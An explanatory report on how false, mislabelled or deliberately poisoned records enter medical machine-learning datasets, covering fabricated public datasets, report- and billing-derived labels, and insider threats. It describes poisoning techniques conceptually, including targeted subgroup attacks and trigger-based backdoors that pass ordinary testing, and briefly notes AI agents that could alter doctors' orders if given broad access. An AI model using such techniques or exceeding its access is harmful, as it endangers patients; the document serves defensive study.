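# Data poisoning risks in medical machine learning from small clinical datasets and shared data pipelines

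## How a diagnostic classifier learns from patient records, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. In medicine, the main concern is diagnostic classifiers, which are programs that take in a patient's X-ray, scan or blood results and return an answer such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A classifier learns its diagnostic rule from the records of past patients with the answers attached. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the recorded ones, so a false record shapes the result just as a true one does. Hospitals also produce false records by accident, so the subject covers ordinary error as well as sabotage.

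### The path of one record

*A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) describes TAIX-Ray, a public collection built from records at University Hospital Aachen in Germany. To X-ray the chest of a patient in intensive care there, a technologist brings a mobile unit to the bed. The image goes into the hospital's image archive, where a radiologist opens it with the patient's earlier scans and laboratory values available. The radiologist fills in a template, grading heart size on one scale and findings such as fluid around the lungs on another, which runs from "none" through "questionable" to "severe". Software then converts the completed form into plain text to fit the hospital's information system.

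The rest of the work happens away from the ward, often years later. Truhn and colleagues wrote a program to turn the plain text back into numbers. They replaced identities with codes, shifted each patient's dates by up to 100 days in either direction, and converted the images from DICOM, the standard hospital format, into ordinary image files. They removed 1,281 studies with missing information, 28,163 with no image, and any where they could not tell which of several images the radiologist had judged. That left 215,381 radiographs from 47,724 patients. The reports came from 134 radiologists, and no image had a second, independent reader.

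Radiologists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dictate their reports as free text to speech-recognition software. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues built a public dataset from the hospital's images and reports, described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (2019). They took the images from the archive and the reports from the electronic health record, the hospital's main file on each patient, then processed the two separately and joined them by study number. Because X-ray machines can burn a patient's name into the image, their software also searched the pixels for text and blacked out anything that appeared to identify the patient.

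Before a classifier can learn from a dictated report, the report must be converted into a label, the answer attached to a training record. For the Boston images and a Stanford collection called CheXpert, researchers get labels from a rule-based program that searches each report for findings and sorts every mention into positive, negative or uncertain. How to label the uncertain mentions is a matter of convention. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, which used both collections, counts them as negative. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) told a language model to count a "possible" finding in a chest CT report as present. The same hesitant phrase from a radiologist can therefore end up as either label without either team having made a mistake.

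Yamagishi and colleagues also compared the language model's labels with the published ones in CT-RATE, a large public collection of chest CT scans. The labels agreed 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% of the time for enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed 99 of the lymph-node disagreements and judged the language model correct in 91. However, they checked the labels against the reports rather than the scans, and reports can be wrong. *Med-AR* (2026), which also uses a language model to label chest X-rays, notes the same limitation and treats such labels as weak supervision. Direct expert labels exist in small numbers. According to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, board-certified radiologists annotated 200 CheXpert studies for tuning and 500 for testing.

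### Training, testing and counting errors

Before training, developers divide the dataset into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook text on radiological regulation, defines the test set as independent data that the training algorithm never uses. Truhn and colleagues used 30,543 patients for training, 9,545 for testing, and the remaining 7,636 for tuning, which means choosing between versions of the model during development. They split the data by patient, not by image. Otherwise, images of one person could end up in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by recognising the person.

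Truhn and colleagues, like most AI developers, call the middle portion the "validation" set. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, asks manufacturers to avoid that usage. In device regulation, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of its intended use. That is a much larger claim than saying the product has been tuned, so "tuning set" is a clearer name for this portion.

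Training itself is repetitive arithmetic. The classifier takes the input x of a record, here the image, and returns a probability of disease, f(x). A loss function ℓ measures how far that probability is from the label y, and the procedure adjusts the classifier to make the average over all n training records as small as it can:

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the labelled answer. Suppose an image shows obvious pneumonia and the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9. If the label is "pneumonia", the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the label is "no pneumonia", the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, and the next adjustment lowers the pneumonia score for this image and others like it.

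Afterwards, developers run the classifier on the test set and count its correct and incorrect diagnoses. The figures below are an invented example with 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "pneumonia" | 90 | 45 |
| Classifier answers "no pneumonia" | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier detects, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5%, but a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would reach 90% without detecting anyone who has it. For reasons like this, studies should report the whole table under the reporting standards for diagnostic tests. *Artificial Intelligence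 Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a systematic review, found many studies that did not give enough figures to reconstruct one. The table's columns also depend on the test patients' labels, so if those are wrong, the percentages will be wrong.

### Contamination and poisoning

A dataset is contaminated when it contains records that are false, mislabelled or not what they are said to be, whatever the cause. Data poisoning is deliberate contamination intended to change what a model learns. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes an attacker who controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the label, the input or both, which can extend to fabricating whole records. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, as summarised by the National Law Review,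 refers to "deliberate injections of inauthentic or maliciously modified data". The guidance is still a draft, but the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

All of these definitions depend on intent, but the loss formula contains inputs and labels, with no term for intent. A pneumonia image labeled "no pneumonia" changes the classifier in the same way whether a radiologist ticked the wrong box or a saboteur edited the file. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example in which a supplier's promotional emails start landing in your spam folder. You could not tell from the folder alone whether the filter went wrong by accident or a competitor flooded you with junk containing the supplier's name until the filter associated that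 name with spam.

Accidental errors alone can measurably harm a classifier. Truhn and colleagues cite an experiment by Sjoding and colleagues with a classifier for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. When the researchers reduced the noise in the labels, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.88 to 0.93. This area is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one.

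Intent matters outside the model, for example in who investigates and what they look for. The *AI Cyber Glossary* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US body that works on cybersecurity in health care, uses intent to separate AI security incidents from other adverse AI events. It distinguishes them "by causation rather than outcome" and lets staff log a single harm as both. Intent also affects which records are wrong. An attacker can choose the patients and the direction of the error, while many accidental errors are scattered. But a labelling program that misreads a certain phrase will misread it every time, and can produce errors as lopsided as an attacker's.

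### What poisoning can do to a classifier

The crudest result of poisoning is worse performance for all patients. Security researchers call this indiscriminate or availability poisoning, because it makes the system useless to the people who rely on it. The simplest method is to flip labels, though NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples. In the table above, both sensitivity and specificity would drop. NIST says standard performance measures can usually detect these attacks. This holds as long as the test labels are correct.

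In targeted poisoning, an attacker tries to cause errors for a chosen patient or group without changing the results for anyone else. Suppose ten of the 100 pneumonia patients in the table are on dialysis, and the clean classifier finds nine of them. A poisoned classifier that misses all ten, and treats everyone else as before, still finds 81 of the 100, and its accuracy falls only from 94.5% to 93.6%. Its sensitivity for dialysis patients, however, falls from 90% to zero. A developer who never breaks the table down by group might attribute the small drop in accuracy to chance. If the target is a single person who is not in the test set, the table may not change at all. NIST describes attacks on whole subpopulations that require little knowledge of the model and only a small number of poisoned records, in proportion to the size of the group.

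A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. In one demonstration, a yellow sticker on a stop sign led the classifier to label it a speed-limit sign, but the classifier worked normally on signs without the sticker. On an X-ray, the trigger might be a small mark in a corner. A backdoored model could then produce exactly the counts in the table on a test set where no image has the mark. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted, would expose the backdoor, but a developer can compute it only by knowing or guessing the trigger.

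A radiologist who checks every label can still miss some attacks, because they leave the label correct and alter the image so slightly that the two still look consistent. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and considers it realistic where an outsider can submit data but somebody else labels it. Because the attacker can't change the labels, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

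Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to the finished classifier. Cinà and colleagues mention an evasion attack in which printed stickers cause a classifier to misread a stop sign. This resembles the backdoor, but the yellow sticker works because someone used the training data to teach the classifier to respond to it. A backdoor attacker therefore needs to influence both the training data and the later input. Evasion exploits weaknesses that classifiers have even after training on clean data, so retraining from scratch on clean records would remove the backdoor but would not prevent evasion.

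An attacker can also tamper with a model before the developer receives it, even if the developer's own records are clean. A second survey, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), covers two situations in which this may happen. In the first, developers download a trained model and adjust it on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. In the second, they have an outside firm do all the training.

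### Small, heterogeneous and multi-party data

Much clinical research uses data unlike the big public collections. For poisoning purposes, a dataset is small when it holds a few hundred or a few thousand patient records. It is heterogeneous when its sites or patient groups differ in equipment, case mix, measurement or labelling. It is multi-party when several organisations supply the records or labels, or train a model together by federated learning, in which each site keeps its records and sends only model updates. The FDA's glossary gives the example of hospitals building a heart disease model this way.

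A dataset can have some of these properties without the others. TAIX-Ray is large and comes from a single hospital, but its radiographs cover ten intensive care wards, and the hospital used film until 2016 and digital detectors after that.

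## How false and mislabelled records enter clinical datasets without an attacker

The TAIX-Ray team could name the hospital, the wards and the number of radiologists behind its labels. Many datasets that researchers use to train medical models come with none of that information. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two such datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. Both are on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset or use one to build a model.

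### Two datasets with no known origin

The stroke dataset has one row per patient, with columns for sex, age, high blood pressure, heart disease, marriage, type of work, urban or rural home, average glucose, body mass index and smoking. The last column is the label, 1 for a patient who had a stroke and 0 for one who did not. A stroke can raise glucose, and the table has no dates, so a developer can't tell whether a glucose value comes from before or after the stroke. Hassan posted a copy of the dataset's description on another data-sharing site as *Stroke Prediction Dataset*. It gives the source only as "(Confidential Source) - Use only for educational purposes".

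Gibson and colleagues judged both datasets against the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 27-item checklist of what authors should report about a clinical prediction model. They picked out nine items that bear on provenance, the documented origin and handling of a record. Such items cover where the data came from and why they were collected, at which centres and between which dates, which patients were eligible, how staff measured each predictor, and how they decided who had the disease. Without the eligibility rule, nobody can tell which patients the model suits. Without knowing how the diagnosis was made, nobody can tell whether "stroke" means one that a neurologist confirmed on a scan or one that a patient reported in a questionnaire. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to Gibson's employer, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026).

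The researchers also found two oddities in the data, thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real clinical tables have missing values because doctors order a test only when they see a reason and patients skip appointments. Two patients of the same age and sex seldom also share a glucose reading and a body mass index to the decimal place.

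Neither sign proves fabrication. Someone may have deleted incomplete rows or copied some rows to enlarge a small group, and in the stroke table, missing answers about smoking are recorded as "Unknown" rather than left blank. The study's February 2026 preprint called both datasets "likely to be simulated or fabricated" (quoted in Duke AI Health's *Friday Roundup*, 2026). The published abstract drops that phrase and concludes that the data's authenticity could not be verified, which is the safer reading.

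Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models from one dataset or the other. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, citing the paper, reports that the studies came from 32 countries and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. It also reports that developers had put a further 11 models into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online.

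The evidence of clinical use is weaker than the count of three suggests. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, another that said the model had diagnosed a stroke, and another that said the team was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These are all authors' own statements, and the one about Indonesia is only a plan. A citation in a patent also doesn't mean that any device contains the model. The researchers found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

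Some authors did name a source, but they did not agree on it. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, one to clinical volunteers, one to health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company, and one to "prestigious healthcare organizations". Someone who read only one of these papers would not have known that others gave a different source.

Reviews make the problem harder to see. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervised the work, calls this a "laundering effect", because readers of a review rarely go back to check the data. For example, *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* (Asadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2024), a review that predates that work, compared 20 studies to see which algorithms did best. Ten of them used Kaggle data, and five of those ten had exactly 5,110 records. The review's table lists "Kaggle" in the same column as a German stroke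 registry and a Chinese cohort of half a million adults. The review named random forests the best algorithm because five studies favoured them, and two of those five had trained on Kaggle data.

### Retractions, and a folder of drooping faces

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets. *Scientific Reports* retracted some of them because their authors could not say where the data came from or whether they were accurate. Before one of the retractions, an author had defended the stroke data by listing 25 other articles that used them. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that, in early July, researchers justified using the stroke table in a new preprint on the grounds that more than 100 research articles had already used it. They took that number from Barnett and his colleagues, who had counted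 those articles as a warning.

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on users to report where their data come from. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the platform, but said such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions. The two tables did not break its terms, so they stayed up. That position is defensible for a site where people go to practise, but it leaves the checking to whoever downloads the file. In 125 studies, the authors, reviewers and editors accepted the data.

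Barnett and Gibson soon found a worse dataset, a Kaggle folder of photographs called "droopy". It was one of the training sets for a model for detecting stroke from a person's face, described in a December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. The folder supposedly held 1,024 images of different patients, but it included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, several other film stars, infants, and many people with Bell's palsy.

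The Bell's palsy images are a more serious fault than the celebrity images, which drew the attention. Bell's palsy is a weakness of the facial nerve that makes one side of the face droop, and doctors need to tell it apart from a stroke. A classifier trained on this folder would learn that the two are the same. The journal retracted the paper on 29 June 2026. Barnett had complained to Kaggle that the images were "scientific nonsense", without result. He then traced four of the photographs to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*, and Kaggle took the dataset down after that journal complained about copyright.

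This evidence doesn't show who made the stroke and diabetes tables or why, and nobody has shown that a model built on them harmed a patient. The tables are a case of suspected contamination. Poisoning requires an intent to change what a model learns, and there is no evidence of that here. Barnett suggests more ordinary motives, such as pressure to publish and the badges Kaggle awards for uploading popular datasets. It is also unknown how typical the two tables are. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 of Kaggle's more than 550,000 datasets to find out whether the researchers "were just unlucky".

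### Labels with no diagnosis behind them

At least two other Kaggle cases suggest that the problem was more than bad luck. In one, a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism in 2019 and assembled a dataset of more than 2,900 faces, half of them labelled "autistic". The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports the psychologist Dorothy Bishop's objection that nobody can confirm whether any of the children has autism without knowing who they are. A child pictured on such a website could be an autistic child's brother or sister, or a model in a stock photograph.

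Kaggle had removed the dataset by May 2022 for breaking the site's terms, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and two other users posted what appear to be copies on Kaggle. By December 2025, at least 90 publications cited some version of the dataset. Springer Nature planned to retract 38, and the engineering society IEEE later attached expressions of concern to 25 articles. Dozens of papers from other publishers still carry no notice, according to Medical Brief. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) contrasts this case with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy, where full-time staff validate new data before uploading them.

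In the other case, more than a dozen papers since 2023 have described models that predict blood type from fingerprints with high accuracy. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), their images appear to come from a single collection, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which contains no information on blood type. If so, someone added the blood-type labels later, from an unknown source.

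A model can't reach high accuracy on invented labels unless something in the images happens to correlate with them. Copies of one fingerprint may have ended up in both the training and test sets, or whoever sorted the files may have given each batch its own blood group. Either way, a good test result doesn't prove that the labels are real.

### Invented hospitals and invented trial patients

False records can also come from a company that sells access to data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of 96,032 patients with COVID-19, supposedly from 671 hospitals on six continents, using records from a small American firm, Surgisphere. According to the analysis, patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died more often, and within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its trial. Reporters then noticed that the paper counted more COVID-19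 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. After Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a paper based on the firm's data on 4 June. Nobody outside Surgisphere has ever confirmed that the records existed.

The retracted papers were statistical analyses and did not produce a classifier. They are relevant here because most of their authors had never seen the raw records, and people who train models on pooled hospital data usually haven't either. The large number of hospitals, 671, made the data look more trustworthy, but it also meant that no reader could contact every hospital to check.

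John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials* (2021), he judged that 73 of them (14%) contained false data. The share was 44% among the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and 2% among the 373 for which he had only the manuscript.

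The 44% is too high to apply to trials in general, since the journal's editors requested some of the spreadsheets for trials they already suspected. The 2% is almost certainly too low, because much of the evidence of false data, such as blocks of values copied from one set of rows to another, doesn't show in a table of averages. Carlisle's results are one editor's judgements about one journal, but the trials he examined were small clinical datasets, and some of the spreadsheets could easily have ended up in a public repository.

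### Merged and copied image sets

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 from chest images had few scans, so they combined whatever was public. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the results, starting with 415 studies, of which 62 met two standard checklists for quality and reproducibility. None of the 62 models was fit for clinical use, but IEEE Spectrum reported that clinics were already using two of them. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that a separate review of 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course also found none fit for use.

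In 16 of the 62 studies, the healthy comparison images were of children's lungs while the COVID-19 images came from adults, and the researchers did not mention the difference. Every label in such a dataset can be correct, since the children did not have COVID-19. But a classifier can separate the two groups by body size alone, in which case it has learned to tell adults from children. These records count as contamination because the researchers present them as a fair sample of patients without the disease, which they are not.

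Roberts and colleagues also warned about "Frankenstein" datasets, which people assemble from other public datasets and release under a new name. A developer who downloads two of them may unknowingly get the same X-ray twice. If one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model is tested on an image it was trained on, which can inflate its test score. Duplicates within the training set can also amplify labelling errors. Each record contributes one term to the average loss, so a mislabelled image that appears three times gets three times the weight.

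The habit continued after the pandemic. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* covers 213 studies and found that Kaggle-hosted collections were the most common source, at about 30.5%. Sixteen did not report their dataset. Many groups combined public sets, either to get more training data or to test a model on outside images. One popular Kaggle collection, Nickparvar's, is itself a merger of three others, so a team that trains on it and tests on one of the three is not testing on outside images. Its compiler wrote that one tumour class in one source seemed to be wrongly sorted, and replaced those images, but people who download the original source still get the old labels.

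Removing duplicate files is only a partial remedy, because different images of one patient can still end up in both the training and test sets. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* uses a public bone dataset without patient identifiers and calls this possible overlap "a fundamental threat to the validity" of its performance estimates.

When many studies reuse one dataset, its faults also look like a consensus. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies, 60 of which relied on a single public dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it. Nothing suggests that those cases are false. But if ten of them had the wrong label, all 60 studies would inherit the same ten errors, and agreement among the studies would be very weak evidence that their results were correct.

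Merging datasets can also remove the signs that Gibson and colleagues relied on. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets, on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions, into 143,960 records that its description presents as individual patients. The procedure removes duplicates and fills in missing values, including whole attributes that one source had and another lacked. A check of the merged data would find no repeated rows, and the filled-in values would explain any suspicious completeness, but any other errors in the three sources would remain.

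### Labels taken from reports and bills

False labels also arise in well-run hospitals with real patients, because somebody has to turn a doctor's judgement into a code. Yamagishi and colleagues checked their chest CT labels only against the written reports. The radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2020) compared labels with the images themselves in *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets*. One of the datasets was ChestX-ray14, which contains more than 100,000 chest X-rays labelled by software that searched the reports. For most findings, the labels' positive predictive value (the share of images with a given label that really show the finding) was 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated.

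Some mislabelling stems from the purpose of radiology reports. A radiologist writes to answer another doctor's question, and may leave out a finding that both of them already know about. Software that treats an unmentioned finding as absent then labels a sick patient as healthy. This will happen most often to patients with long-standing illness, because their doctors already know about their findings.

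Diagnosis codes are another convenient source of labels. Hospitals attach them to each stay, largely for billing, and a researcher can extract thousands in an afternoon. McCormick and colleagues (2015) reviewed 77 studies of these codes in *Validity of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Stroke in Administrative Databases*. Patients with a code from the broad group for diseases of the brain's blood vessels usually had such a disease, but in most studies no more than 68% of them had had an acute stroke. The narrower code for a stroke caused by a blocked vessel was correct for 82% or more of patients in at least half the studies. The error rate therefore depends partly on which codes the researcher picks.

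Payment incentives can also push errors in one direction. In *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*, Silverman and Skinner (2004) found that the share of American hospital patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections who were billed in the best-paid category rose between 1989 and 1996 by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals and 23 points in for-profit ones. It is unlikely that patients at for-profit hospitals were getting sicker so much faster. A classifier trained on codes from both kinds of hospital would learn billing practices along with medical patterns. The payment rules have changed since then, but hospitals still assign codes to get paid.

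### People who are not patients

Researchers who recruit online often never meet their participants. If a study pays people with a certain disease to fill in a survey or send in recordings, some people will falsely claim to have it to get the money, and some will enrol several times under different names. Morrow and colleagues (2025), in a BMJ editorial on these impostor participants, cite a review of 23 studies, 18 of which had found impostors, at rates from 3% to 94%.

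Reported rates of impostor participants vary too widely to give a typical figure, and researchers are more likely to look for impostors, and to write about them, when something has already gone wrong. Impostors pose little risk to a hospital's X-ray archive, but they matter for datasets of symptoms, voices or phone photographs that volunteers send in. The errors in those datasets are mostly healthy people recorded as ill, because a healthy person has to claim the illness to qualify and few people with the illness gain anything by denying it.

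### Notes and records written by AI

Doctors increasingly let a language model draft their notes from a recording of the consultation. These drafts contain invented statements, called hallucinations, and leave out information. In a 2026 review for *NEJM AI*, quoted by Duke AI Health, Goel and colleagues put the reported rates in medical uses at around 1.5% for hallucinations and 3% to 4% for omissions. Asgari and colleagues (2025) found similar rates in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences of AI-written notes and found that 1.47% were hallucinations. They judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care if uncorrected.

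At a hallucination rate of 1.5% per sentence, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance (1 − 0.985³⁰) of containing at least one hallucination, if errors are independent. Most of these would not affect the diagnosis that a particular classifier predicts, and a doctor who reads the draft will catch some. Omissions may be worse for training data, even though they look milder. Labelling software often records a disease as absent when the note doesn't mention it, so an omission can cause a sick patient to be labelled healthy but almost never the reverse.

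It is still unknown how many such errors have become labels in training sets. The error rates come from tests of the notes, so the claim that these errors reach the labels is an inference. It is a small one, because developers already use language models to read reports and assign labels.

Wholly synthetic records have entered circulation. *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* (Uddin, 2025) contains 50,000 records that the language model GPT-4o generated in imitation of the Kaggle stroke table, which may itself be invented. Uddin says that no real patient information went into the records, but offers them for research as well as teaching. Uddin also deliberately included missing values so that students could practise handling them. Someone who found the file without its description would therefore see the gaps they expect in real data.

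Data files sometimes get separated from their descriptions. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) trained a model on 1,000 public records, and its authors say they cannot tell whether the measurements came from real patients, a simulation or a mixture of the two. They treat the data as a benchmark for comparing methods, and the records are suitable for little else.

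Developers also create synthetic patients themselves. Stroke is rare in most datasets, so they often use SMOTE, which generates artificial stroke patients with values between those of similar stroke patients in the data. Seven studies in the review by Asadi and colleagues did this, six of them with Kaggle data. If a healthy person is mislabelled as a stroke patient, SMOTE can generate several similar artificial patients with the same wrong label, none of whom has a hospital record to check.

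### Random errors and errors that push one way

For each route, the table gives the strength of the evidence, any measured frequency, and the direction of the errors. The frequencies count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the routes.

| Route | How well documented | How common | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tables of unknown origin | Well, for two datasets (Gibson and colleagues) | 125 studies used them; share of all public datasets unknown | Unknown |
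| Public images with unverified labels | Well, in several cases | At least 90 publications cite the autism faces | One way where a look-alike condition gets the disease label |
| Invented multi-hospital records | One major case, Surgisphere | Unknown | Whichever way the inventor chooses |
| Fabricated trial data | Measured at one journal (Carlisle) | 14% of submitted trials | Probably one way, towards the result the authors wanted |
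| Merged and copied image sets | Well, in reviews | 16 of 62 COVID-19 studies used children as controls | One way |
| Labels extracted from reports | Measured repeatedly | About 4% disagreement overall and 21% for lymph nodes in one CT dataset | Often one way, because software repeats its mistakes |
| Billing codes | Measured repeatedly | Up to a third or more wrong for acute stroke with broad codes | One way where a diagnosis pays better |
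| Impostor participants | Measured in individual studies | 3% to 94% where researchers found them | Mostly one way, healthy people labelled sick |
| AI-written notes | Errors in notes measured; effect on training data not | About 1.5% hallucinations, 3% to 4% omissions | Omissions one way, hallucinations mixed |
| Synthetic records | Individual cases | Unknown | Repeats the errors of the source |

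The last column matters because a classifier can average out errors that fall at random, but will learn errors that follow a pattern. Take all the patients whose X-rays look alike in some respect, and let p be the share who really have pneumonia. With plenty of records, a classifier that minimises the loss described earlier will assign these patients a probability of pneumonia equal to the share labelled "pneumonia". Suppose it predicts pneumonia when that probability is above one half.

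If clerical slips swap a fraction e of all labels in both directions, the share with the label becomes

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

When p is one half, this is also one half, whatever e is. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, every group stays on the same side of one half. The classifier's predicted probabilities move closer to one half, but its predicted labels do not change.

Now suppose the errors go only one way, and a fraction r of the patients with pneumonia get the label "no pneumonia". The share with the label becomes

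p(1 − r)

If r is 30%, p(1 − r) rises above one half only when p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. A group of patients in which 65% have pneumonia will now get the answer "no pneumonia". If r is 50% or more, no group will get the answer "pneumonia", however obvious the disease is on the image.

An r of 50% would be hard to overlook across a whole dataset, but it might be missed in a single group of patients. In the invented test, dialysis patients made up 10 of the 100 pneumonia cases. If reports fail to mention pneumonia in half of all dialysis patients who have it, only about 5% of the pneumonia cases in the dataset have the wrong label. A classifier that can recognise dialysis patients, for example from a catheter on the X-ray, may still learn to classify all of them as not having pneumonia. If the test labels come from the same reports, half of the dialysis patients with pneumonia are also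 labelled healthy in the test set, so the classifier's failure to detect their pneumonia is scored as correct.

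## Who could insert or alter records deliberately, and how likely it is

Someone who deliberately falsifies records can choose which way the errors skew the data, and may not need to break into a system to do it. Many people create, edit, code and sort patient records as part of their jobs, and any of them could enter false information.

### Who can change a record at work

Insiders with routine access are the most realistic attackers, according to *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). These insiders include radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care in the electronic health record, data analysts and research coordinators. The paper assumes that they can alter only the data their jobs already give them access to, not the model's code or the computers that train it.

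A technologist who takes X-rays controls the image and the patient details attached to it, but the label comes from the radiologist's report. The technologist could therefore file an image under the wrong patient but could not mark a case of pneumonia as healthy. A clinical coder, who assigns diagnosis codes, can change the labels when researchers take them from those codes. Neither usually knows which records will end up in a training set, because developers often assemble a dataset years later, using selection rules that did not exist when the patient was in hospital. Poisoning a particular model would therefore be hard for an insider, unless the hospital regularly retrains that model on its own archive.

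Annotators and research coordinators, by contrast, know that they are producing training data. If four annotators divide 1,000 images equally and each image is read once, each annotator decides 250 labels. A research coordinator enrols patients and types in their measurements, so they can change inputs and labels or leave patients out. A data analyst who merges files from several hospitals can do the same to all of them at once. Research staff do sometimes misuse their access. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York has acknowledged improper use of patient information in radiology AI research, though the information is not known to have been altered (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

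A partner hospital has full control over the records it sends, and privacy rules often stop the other partners from inspecting the originals. In federated learning, the hospital can also tamper with its model updates. Companies that sell data, labelling or pretrained models have the widest reach, since one altered product can go to every customer.

Software can now write to patient records too. According to *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could modify doctors' orders if hospitals give them broad access. It cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. The survey was for Imprivata, a digital security company that could benefit from such a finding, and it measured unapproved use rather than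 altered records.

### What they might gain

Abtahi and colleagues consider five goals an attacker might have: harming particular groups of patients, sabotaging an institution, undermining a competitor, serving an ideology, and personal gain. They do not estimate how common any of these is. Only personal gain has a long documented history as a motive for altering medical records.

American doctors and hospitals try to maximize payments from insurers, who try to minimize them, and much of this conflict is over billing codes. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and upcoding, billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant. *From expansion to intelligent governance*, a review of health insurance reform in China, cites an American estimate that fraudulent claims make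 up 3% to 10% of all health spending.

Some of the distortion involves no fraud. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes, in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead. Every code on such a bill is accurate, but a classifier trained on the bills would learn that patients with obesity rarely have metabolic syndrome, when they are the patients most likely to have it.

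Almost none of this is poisoning, because the person filling in the bill wants to influence an insurer and probably isn't thinking about a model.

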